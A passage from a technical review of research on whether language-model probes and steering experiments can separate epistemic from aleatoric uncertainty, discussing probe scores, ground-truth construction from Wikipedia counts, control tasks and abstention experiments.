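where r is a stronger reference model in place of the truth. They then tried to predict this number from the ensemble spread, from the entropy of one member, and from that member's embedding.

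For each public family, the researchers took 96 passages of recent web text and sampled 32 positions from each, all with at least 64 tokens of preceding text. They trained the predictors on 48 passages (1,536 contexts) and tested them on 40 others (1,280 contexts). They left out the remaining eight because they had already used them to choose a reference for Pythia. For spread and entropy, they fitted a straight line. They trained the probe using the 2024 recipe, setting aside a quarter of its training contexts for validation.

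These are the R² values on the test contexts, for the largest models tested in each family:

| Ensemble | Reference | Spread | Entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, three with 410 million weights | MPT-30B | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide, three with 598 million | OLMo-7B | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, 14 billion each | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
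| Delphi, three with 9.7 billion | Delphi 25B | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

Spread is the best predictor in every row of the table and the probe is the worst, but even the best result leaves almost half of the variation unexplained. On the character-level models, however, entropy was more accurate than spread at every size.

R² can be negative even when a probe ranks the contexts correctly, because it depends on the size of the errors:

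R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true values).

Suppose three contexts have true values of 1, 2 and 3 bits, which have a variance of 2/3. Predicting 3, 4 and 5 bits puts the contexts in the right order, but the mean squared error is 4, six times the variance, so R² is −5. The Qwen probe's mean squared error was 2.35 times the variance, and the Delphi probe's was 2.59 times.

A probe that found nothing useful in the embeddings could still score close to 0 by predicting the average. Scores far below 0 therefore suggest a bad fit and can't show that the information is absent. Penalizing large weights is a common remedy when a probe has more weights than training examples, but the published settings include only early stopping.

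### How far this counts against the 2024 result

The high AUROC in 2024 is compatible with the negative R² here because the 2024 probes only had to sort tokens into two classes within an entropy band, and they were trained on far more text.

More data might not be enough to improve the probe much, though. When Ahdritz and colleagues trained a linear regression on unbalanced Wikipedia tokens, it barely improved on the smaller model's entropy despite the much larger training set. Linear probes seem to have trouble predicting an amount even when they can easily sort tokens into two classes.

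The comparison also favours the spread by construction. The identity for p holds for the reference r too, so the target equals the spread plus KL(r‖q̄). It is unclear how much of the spread's R² comes from being part of the target.

Entropy and the probe are also at a disadvantage because they use only one ensemble member, while the target is the average error of all members. This matters most for Qwen, whose members are from different generations. The probe uses embeddings from Qwen2.5-14B, but half of its target is the error of Qwen3-14B. Spread also has its largest lead over entropy in this family. A fairer comparison would have every method predict the error of the one model whose embeddings the probe uses.

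Even so, a developer with a few dozen labelled passages would do better with entropy than with this probe, and better still with an ensemble if one is available. The probe's remaining advantage is that it takes less compute. It needs one model and one weighted sum per token, whereas measuring the ensemble's spread requires running every member.

All these scores also depend on the reference model. About a fifth of Qwen2.5-72B's loss is reducible, as estimated from scaling curves, and the target leaves out whatever the reference and the ensemble both lack. A stricter test needs questions whose true answers are known independently of any model.

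### Labels from a database

Ahdritz and colleagues tried to build such a test with their Wikidata prompts. The labels come from the database, not from a larger model's confidence. Uncertainty after "Stockholm is located in ___" would count as epistemic, and uncertainty after "Sweden is home to ___" as aleatoric.

The attempt failed, but they still thought the idea was worth pursuing. They suggested using narrower categories, putting more worked examples in the prompt, and having language models write more varied wording. They also suggested removing prompts that a particular large model answers wrongly, which would again require a larger model, but only as a filter.

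Even with better prompts, a probe could score highly by recognising phrases such as "is home to" if the prompts came from a handful of templates. The number of right answers also doesn't determine which kind of uncertainty a model has. A model that has learned almost nothing about Sweden would be uncertain after "Sweden is home to ___" partly because many answers are right and partly because it hasn't learned them. Separating these two kinds of uncertainty requires a probability for each right answer.

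### Estimating the true distribution from Wikipedia

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, estimated these probabilities for two existing sets of questions with several right answers. Their versions, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions. They searched English Wikipedia for passages that mention both the question's keywords and one of the right answers, then used a language model trained to recognise implications to check that each passage states the fact. They estimated p for each answer as its share of the passages.

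One question asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*. The search found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so p is 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna, with an entropy of 0.91 bits. The reasoning is that a perfect model with unlimited data would reproduce the frequencies in its training text, which commonly includes Wikipedia.

Tomov and colleagues estimate a model's own distribution by sampling 30 answers, grouping those that mean the same and adding up the probabilities in each group. The epistemic uncertainty is the KL divergence from the Wikipedia distribution to the model's. This splits the cross-entropy the same way as for single tokens, but over whole answers.

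When a question has exactly one right answer, entropy is a good guide to missing knowledge, as Tomov and colleagues prove. If a model gives no answer more than 50% probability, the right answer gets at most 50%, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 1 bit. A model can still be confidently wrong when entropy is low, but each such error adds so much to the loss that a model with a low average loss can't make many of them.

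Neither argument works when several answers are right. In the *Frozen* example, a model that says "Elsa" 67% of the time and "Anna" 33% of the time has 0.91 bits of entropy and no epistemic uncertainty. A model that says "Elsa" every time has zero entropy. Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 1% to any right answer that never appears among the samples, so the second model's epistemic uncertainty is about 1.28 bits. Ranking the models by entropy would wrongly place the first above the second in epistemic uncertainty.

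The example also shows a weakness of the KL divergence, which counts a preference for one right answer as missing knowledge. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, and it may have learned Anna's name as well. This is a particular problem for models trained as assistants. Tomov and colleagues found that these models gave a single answer to most questions, even ambiguous ones. They regard this as a failure to represent the distribution, but one correct name is enough for a user who asked for one princess.

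Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown language models approach the Wikipedia frequencies as their training data grow. They did compare the frequencies with counts from two other large text collections, RedPajama and the Pile, and found similar distributions and similar scores for the methods under test.

### How the probes fared

The probes read the embedding of the last token of the question, before the model starts its answer. Tomov and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict the epistemic uncertainty of six models, namely the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. They scored each method by concordance, the chance that it ranks the question with more epistemic uncertainty above the one with less. As with AUROC, guessing gives 0.5. TriviaQA serves as the set with one right answer per question:

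| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest score among the six models. Every method's scores drop sharply on ambiguous questions. Iterative prompting does no better than ordinary semantic entropy, even though it was designed for questions with several right answers.

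Tomov and colleagues' conclusion from these scores, that embeddings reveal nothing beyond what the output distribution already contains, is too strong for their own results on MAQA*. The linear probe has the best score there, or ties for it with the nonlinear probe, for all six models. It beats the best output-based method by 0.02 to 0.06. These margins are small for a set of 468 questions, and all six models answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. The probe also learned from labels, which the other methods don't need. Still, a probe that only reconstructed the output distribution should not outperform them so regularly.

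On AmbigQA*, by contrast, the linear probe does worse than semantic entropy for all three base models and about as well for the assistants. This may be partly because a considerable share of these questions have almost no ambiguity according to the Wikipedia counts, which helps entropy. MAQA is the only existing dataset Tomov and colleagues know of whose ambiguity would remain even if the questions were worded more precisely. MAQA* is therefore a cleaner test of aleatoric uncertainty than AmbigQA*, though it is smaller.

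Tomov and colleagues also trained probes on a yes-or-no version of the task, where the label is whether the epistemic uncertainty is at least 1 bit. The AUROCs for the base version of Gemma 3 12B are:

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The pattern is the same, though the linear probe leads by more on MAQA*. Across the three base models, it scores 0.64 to 0.69 on both ambiguous sets, far below the 2024 scores of 0.9 or more. Limited data may partly explain the lower scores. Even AmbigQA* has fewer questions than the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama 3.1 8B embedding, so a probe can easily fit chance patterns.

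### Why the ensemble failed here

The ensemble's score of 0.50 to 0.51 on MAQA* seems to contradict the results of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, where disagreement was the best predictor. Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of error. Tomov and colleagues give the example of an ensemble in which each member is certain of a different answer. If all those answers are right and equally common, the pooled prediction is perfect, so they count no epistemic uncertainty even though the members disagree as much as possible. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues average the members' errors, so they would count a large error here, because each member is badly wrong about the distribution. The same difference arises to a lesser degree in the case with 80% and 20% for token A, where A and B are equally common.

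The choice of ensemble members probably matters too. Tomov and colleagues combined Llama, Gemma and Qwen, whose developers trained them on different data. One model may favour "Elsa" and another "Anna" even if neither lacks a fact. Members that differ only in their seed should be less likely to disagree in this way.

### Better models make entropy a worse guide

Tomov and colleagues also tested four sizes of Gemma 3. Between the 1-billion-weight and 27-billion-weight models, semantic entropy's concordance rises from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but falls from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. They attribute the fall to small models often not having learned the answers and producing arbitrary ones, so that their high entropy reflects missing knowledge. A large model has learned most of the answers, and more of its remaining entropy comes from questions with several right answers. A method that separates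 the two kinds of uncertainty therefore becomes more useful as models improve, provided that it works on text with several acceptable continuations.

None of this repeats the 2024 task with known distributions. The original probes had to pick out, from tokens with similar entropy, those with only one right continuation. Tomov and colleagues trained their probes to predict how far a model's answers were from the truth, which also depends on how much the model has learned. A closer test would be to train a probe on AmbigQA* questions where a model's entropy is between 2 and 3 bits, to tell those with one dominant answer from those with several. Both types occur in the same dataset, so the probe could not succeed just by recognising a question's source. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark with exact ground-truth uncertainty, could allow a similar test without estimating the true distribution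 from counts.

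## Do the results show that models represent the two kinds of uncertainty internally?

Ahdritz and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that language models naturally contain internal representations of different types of uncertainty. In a footnote, they imagine an internal "flag" that marks epistemic uncertainty. But "representation" has several meanings, and claiming that a model represents uncertainty in some of those senses requires much stronger evidence than a good probe score.

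The weakest claim is that a probe can decode the type of uncertainty from an embedding. To support this, the probe has to classify new tokens better than methods that use only obvious properties of the text. A stronger claim is that the embeddings contain one general direction for the type of uncertainty, so the same weighted sum works on encyclopedia articles, code and conversation. Researchers can test this by applying one unchanged probe to many kinds of text. The strongest claim is that the model uses the information to compute its output. A probe only reads embeddings, so its score cannot establish this. Researchers have to change the embeddings along the probe's direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

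### What the probe has to detect

In the 2024 tests, the entropy band already ensures that the smaller model is unsure, so the probe only has to detect whether the context requires one specific answer. That is mainly a property of the text. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude only that models "know what is *knowable*", which doesn't require the embedding to contain information about gaps in the model's own knowledge.

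One could check this by training the probe on another model's embeddings of the same text while keeping LLaMA 7B's labels. If that probe did equally well, it would be detecting something that any competent language model computes about the text. Ahdritz and colleagues did not try this. *From Signals to Transfer* found that, for correctness probes, another model's embeddings sometimes worked better than those of the model that wrote the text.

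### Names, dates and digits

Ahdritz and colleagues observe that the tokens on which only the larger model is certain tend to be dates, people's names and technical terms. A probe could therefore do well by detecting that a name or a date comes next. This shortcut often gives the right answer, since a date of birth, for example, has only one correct value. It fails on "Famous Swedish scientists include ___", where many names would fit, and on the last word of a proverb, which is fixed but is neither a name nor a date.

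Balancing the classes for each preceding token removes some of these clues. For example, LLaMA splits numbers into digits, and balancing makes the two labels about equally common after the digit 7. But the probe can still use longer phrases such as "had a population of".

A labelled example from the code set shows why recognising digits is not enough. The example is a table where the numbers at the end of each row increase by one from row to row, so anyone who notices the pattern can predict them exactly. A number in the middle varies irregularly, and in one row a 9 in that number has the aleatoric-like label. The tokens in both the predictable and the irregular numbers are digits.

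The probes' partial success on code, debates and forum posts is only weak evidence that they don't rely on names, dates and numbers as cues, because these occur in all kinds of text. Scoring the probes separately on digits, names and ordinary words would test this more directly, but Ahdritz and colleagues don't report separate scores.

They also don't compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the words of the context. The value of this comparison is clear from work by Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, on a different property. They gave Qwen2.5-7B physics problems containing an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They then trained a linear probe to predict whether changing this detail would substantially lower the model's confidence in the correct answer. On 135 groups of problems, the AUROCs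 were:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, layer 18 | 0.760 |
| Classifier trained on the model's entropy | 0.727 |
| Classifier trained on the words of the prompt | 0.651 |

The words alone account for more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, and Mishra and colleagues treat the probe and the entropy classifier as performing about equally well. The entropy band in the 2024 tests largely rules out entropy as an explanation, but those tests don't compare the probe with a word-based classifier.

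### How much layer 1 can reveal

The closest test to that comparison is one in which Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes on different layers of Pythia 1.4B. They found that layer 1 already contains enough information to distinguish the classes, although middle layers work best. They describe the layer 1 result as a loose upper bound on what a probe could achieve with shallow cues from the text.

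Before layer 1, an embedding contains information only about its own token. Layer 1 adds a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens, so in "Vänern is the largest lake in ___", the embedding at "in" may contain traces of "largest" and "lake". A linear probe can weight these traces, much like a classifier that adds up scores for the words in a prompt. One layer gives the model little computation with which to identify Vänern, let alone determine whether it has learned where the lake is.

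So a probe can work on Pythia even if the model hasn't computed anything elaborate about its own knowledge. But probes on later layers do better than probes on layer 1, which suggests that further processing helps.

However, layer 1's score is only a rough estimate of what surface cues can achieve. It may be too high, because layer 1 can compute more than simple word cues. Some surface patterns could also take more than one layer to detect, in which case the score may be too low. For example, to recognise the standard template for an article on a Yemeni sub-district, a model may have to combine several words in the right order. Some of the improvement in later layers may therefore come from recognising templates better.

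Ahdritz and colleagues ran this comparison only on Wikipedia and reported no layer 1 scores for LLaMA, whose probes perform better than Pythia's. Testing Pythia's layer 1 probe on code would show whether the cues it uses are specific to Wikipedia.

### Could the probe have memorised its labels?

A probe is trained, so a high score may partly reflect what it has memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task. If the real task is to identify parts of speech, the control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Lake" might always have label 7. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

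Here are two invented probes:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 94% | 60% | 34 points |
| Large | 96% | 92% | 4 points |

The large probe is slightly more accurate, but its score is weaker evidence about the embeddings because a probe that large can learn almost any assignment of labels to words.

Ahdritz and colleagues report no control task. Testing on separate articles prevents the probe from benefiting from memorised articles, but it could still benefit from memorised phrases that recur across articles. A suitable control would assign a random label to each pair of preceding tokens, rather than to each single token, because balancing has already made single preceding tokens uninformative.

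A linear probe with 4,096 inputs and a constant can give any combination of labels to 4,097 points, provided that the points have no special alignment. It could therefore memorise labels for about 4,000 phrases if each phrase always had the same embedding. Memorising them is harder in practice because a phrase's embedding also depends on the rest of the context.

Two of the 2024 results suggest that memorisation is not the main explanation. On LLaMA's layer 16, a nonlinear probe with more than 8 million weights has no higher AUROC on Wikipedia than the linear probe, although it could memorise far more. The linear probe also works on code, which would contain few of the phrases it had learned. However, these results don't measure selectivity.

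Mishra and colleagues adapt the control task by comparing one of their results with results for shuffled labels. This can show whether a score might be due to chance. But if every example receives its own random label, memorising the training labels does not help on the test set, and even a powerful probe scores about 0.5. A control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense gives a word the same label every time it appears, so a probe that memorises labels will also do well on new text.

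### One direction or several?

In the 2024 transfer results, probes trained on Wikipedia kept some but not all of their accuracy on other kinds of text, which suggests that these kinds of text partly share a direction. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025), by contrast, reports several directions that predict whether a model's output is correct, many of them nearly perpendicular to one another. The "types" in its title depend on the data and task and do not correspond to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Middle layers predicted correctness best, and larger models did not necessarily do better.

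Two probes can have perpendicular directions and still read the same information. Suppose an embedding stores the same signal in two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and one probe uses only h₁ while the other uses only h₂. Their directions would be perpendicular, yet each probe would work equally well on the other's data. Testing transfer is therefore more informative than measuring the angle between the probes.

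Some researchers have looked for directions that correspond to particular sources of uncertainty. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) reports that a linear boundary separates the embeddings of clear and ambiguous medical questions. Ambiguity in a question is one source of aleatoric uncertainty, but a direction for ambiguity might not detect others. For example, it might miss the uncertainty in "Vänern is ___", which is not ambiguous but has many possible continuations.

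A more detailed scheme comes from Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*. They define directions for ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty without training a probe. They start from words that express each kind of doubt and words that express certainty. For each word a, they calculate which direction in a middle layer tends to raise that word's score in the output:

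g_a = (W diag(γ) J̄)ᵀ e_a.

Here e_a selects the word, W converts the final embedding into token scores, and γ rescales that embedding. J̄ is the average effect of a small change in the middle layer on the final layer, at the same position or a later one. The ambiguity direction, for example, is the average direction of the ambiguity words minus that of the matching certainty words, with all lengths scaled to 1.

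In a preliminary test, Braun and colleagues compared embeddings from pairs of prompts that differed in one kind of uncertainty. When they converted the differences back into words, those for ambiguity favoured "ambiguous", those for conflicting evidence favoured "controversial", and those for missing information favoured "cannot" and "unable". This is better evidence for separate representations than the four directions are, because the prompts did not contain the category names.

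The final directions are perpendicular because Braun and colleagues put the original directions in a matrix B and replace it with B(BᵀB)^(−1/2), which makes them perpendicular whatever their original angles. If there were only two directions, about 37 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.8), this step would rotate each by about 27 degrees. So the final angles can't show that the model itself separates ambiguity from missing information.

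Braun and colleagues also report that their confidence score beats established methods on three reasoning models and four benchmarks. But the score multiplies the signal from these directions by the average predictive entropy, and the benchmarks test whether it predicts errors, so its success is not direct evidence that the four categories are correct.

Looking for one universal direction also poses a conceptual problem. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) follows Hüllermeier and Waegeman in arguing that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the setting. A direction that separates them for next tokens may therefore not separate them for whole answers.

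### Probes with other targets

Many probes detect something related to epistemic uncertainty but do not distinguish it from aleatoric uncertainty. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen et al., 2024) trains probes to estimate semantic entropy from a single pass through the model, which avoids repeated sampling but predicts only the amount of uncertainty and not its type.

The probes of Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, predict whether a model will recall a particular fact. They asked about football players, films, cities and songs, using facts from Wikidata. They counted a fact as known if more of the right answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most probable tokens than in the least probable 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. The probe reads the embedding at the end of the prompt, before the model gives its answer.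 On test data, the results were:

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.55 | 82% | 82% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.84 | 83% | 80% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.86 | 83% | 75% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 79% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.90 | 82% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 83% | 56% |

Accuracy is misleading for the smaller Pythia models because their classes are very unequal in size. Pythia 70M's probe is 82% accurate but has learned almost nothing, as its AUROC shows. Tamoyan and colleagues found that the signal appears only above a minimum model size, emerges early in training, and is strongest in middle layers.

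Their definition of "known" is generous, since a fact can count as known even if the model ranks the right token 400th and almost never produces it. The definition also excludes many intermediate cases, which makes the task easier, as the gap in the 2024 tests did.

Surface cues are a problem here too. Tamoyan and colleagues found that some of their sentence templates created false correlations, so they switched to one that did not. Even with that template, some kinds of fact may be harder to recall than others. A probe could therefore beat random guessing by recognising which kind of fact the prompt was about, without detecting whether the model had stored that particular fact.

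An ideal version of each probe would respond differently to the same cases:

| Case | Epistemic-aleatoric probe | Semantic entropy probe | Factual recall probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model guesses among several countries for Vänern | Epistemic-like | High | Forgotten |
| Model confidently places Vänern in Finland | Outside the entropy band | Low | Forgotten |
| Model has learned two correct answers and gives either | Aleatoric-like | High | Known |

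This assumes that the larger model's label is correct and that, in the first and last cases, the smaller model's entropy is in the band. Only the epistemic-aleatoric probe is meant to identify the type of uncertainty. The recall probe detects whether the model's answer is correct, so it also covers confident errors, which the 2024 probes do not. Combining the two would come closer to the full definition of epistemic uncertainty, because the epistemic-aleatoric probe detects whether the context has a single answer and the recall probe detects whether the model can supply it.

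### Why next-token training might produce such a representation

Models learn only to predict text, so it is not obvious why they would distinguish kinds of uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues compare this with research on internal representations of truth. Distinguishing facts from falsehoods can help a model predict text, because most statements on the internet are roughly true. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of distinguishing kinds of uncertainty is less clear.

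The paper suggests that factual tokens may depend more on information from earlier in the prompt. If an article has already named the country where Vänern lies, copying that name is a good way to predict it later. Copying an earlier adjective after "Vänern is ___" is less reliable. A model that distinguishes these contexts can copy more selectively and so reach a lower loss. ICLT tests for this behaviour, and its modest success on LLaMA is consistent with the explanation.

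A simpler account is that the distinction is a by-product of ordinary grammar and meaning. To predict the token after "the largest lake in", a model has to give places more probability. An embedding that contains this information also indicates that the context probably has few right answers, even if the model doesn't represent uncertainty separately. Good probe scores are compatible with either account.

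Researchers could test whether a model uses the probe's direction by adding it to the embeddings while the model processes a prompt containing a hint. If the model uses the direction to control when it copies the hint, the probability of the hinted token should rise. It should rise less, or not at all, without a hint, because otherwise the direction may simply favour certain tokens. Ahdritz and colleagues report no such intervention, so their probe scores don't show whether the model uses the direction.

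### Changing the embeddings

Other researchers have changed a model's internal state and measured the effect on its behaviour, a technique called steering. The steering study most closely related to missing knowledge is *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). According to Tamoyan and colleagues, Ferrando and colleagues found linear features that separate entities about which a model can recall at least three facts from entities it does not recognise. Chat models reuse these features when they refuse to answer. By changing the features, Ferrando and colleagues could make a model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

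This is causal evidence about whether the model has knowledge, which is one part of epistemic uncertainty. But recognising an entity does not mean that the model can recall every fact about it. In Tamoyan and colleagues' dataset for Gemma 2 2B, 1,865 of 3,669 entities were neither completely known nor completely forgotten. These features also do not distinguish questions with one answer from questions with many.

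Stolfo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that make the next-token distribution flatter or more concentrated, with little direct effect on which tokens the model favours. These neurons control the amount of uncertainty, but a flatter distribution could reflect either missing knowledge or several acceptable continuations.

The most thorough experiment on confidence is by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave models factual questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Models abstained more often when their original confidence had been low. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the other factors they tested as explanations.

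For the causal test, Kumaran and colleagues selected 25 questions on which Gemma 3 27B was confident and 25 on which it was not. It had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups did not differ in accuracy. The difference between their average embeddings gave a direction v. While the model answered other questions, they replaced its embedding r in a chosen layer with

r + αv,

where v had 3% of the typical length of an embedding in that layer and α was between 0.5 and 2. They reversed v to lower the model's confidence. The changes were therefore small, at most about 6% of an embedding's length. Even so, the model abstained less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it.

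This is strong evidence that the direction affects behaviour. It is less certain that the direction represents only confidence, because Kumaran and colleagues chose the questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with the probability it gave to abstaining. The model was therefore also closer to abstaining on the uncertain questions, and v may partly encode a preference for the fifth option. Using mediation analysis, they attribute most of the effect to a shift in confidence between the answers and abstention, not to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But a direct push towards the fifth option would also shift confidence in this way.

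*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a related test on Gemma 4 31B. The researchers isolated the part of a direction for stated confidence that does not overlap with a direction for the model's output probabilities. Steering the model along this part towards low confidence increased abstention, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. Whether the model abstains therefore seems to depend on more than its output probabilities.

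Both experiments concern how confident a model is. Every question Kumaran and colleagues used has a right answer among its options, so their results cannot show whether a model would react differently when its uncertainty comes from there being many acceptable answers.

*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) describes a method for steering middle layers towards greater confidence, measured by how closely an embedding aligns with the output weights of its most probable token. The method targets the amount of uncertainty and does not identify its source. If the most probable token is wrong, a closer alignment could make the model more confident in its error.

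Only the *U-Space* experiments steer along directions named after different sources of uncertainty. Braun and colleagues found that this can make a model hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions. But they built the directions to raise the scores of words like "ambiguous", so the more hesitant writing is not surprising. Hesitation and lower confidence are also changes in the amount of uncertainty rather than its type. Steering would show that the model uses the type if steering towards ambiguity made it ask what the user means and steering towards missing information made it look for a fact.

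Mishra and colleagues intervened without using a probe's direction, by disabling four attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B. Across 20 groups of physics problems, this removed about 97% of the drop in confidence caused by irrelevant details, with each group's improvement capped at 100%. Random changes of the same size removed about 2%. The result shows that those heads contribute to the drop in confidence, but not that the model uses the direction found by the layer 18 probe.

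### Information that does not lead to abstention

Even an accurate probe may detect something that has little influence on what a model does. In a small 2026 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, researchers trained linear probes to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Of the 3,369 questions, taken from the SelfAware dataset, 1,031 were unanswerable, for example because they were subjective, hypothetical or about the future. The layer 15 probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 97.4%, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

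The model also abstained on about 27% of the answerable questions, so whether it abstained was hardly related to whether a question was answerable. Among the unanswerable questions, the ones it answered were on average slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the direction than the ones it abstained on. If the model used this direction to decide when to abstain, we would expect the opposite.

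The true gap may be smaller than the measured one. SelfAware's answerable questions came from existing quiz datasets, while its unanswerable ones were collected separately, so the probe could have learned differences in style between the sources. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and the researchers checked only 15 of its judgements by hand. Giving an opinion on a subjective question is also not necessarily a mistake. Answerability is not the same as either kind of uncertainty, since an open-ended question can have many good answers.

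The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues do not contradict this result, because they tested confidence among fixed options with a prompt that explicitly encouraged the model to abstain when no answer was clearly correct. Even with this prompt, Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. Whether internal information affects a model's behaviour therefore seems to depend on the model and the instructions as well as on the embeddings.

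Training from human feedback may not teach models to use such information. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that human supervisors can correct only the errors they recognise, so a model may never learn to express uncertainty on questions its supervisors can't check. A probe could supply a training signal in these cases, but only if it detects missing knowledge and not just a style of question.
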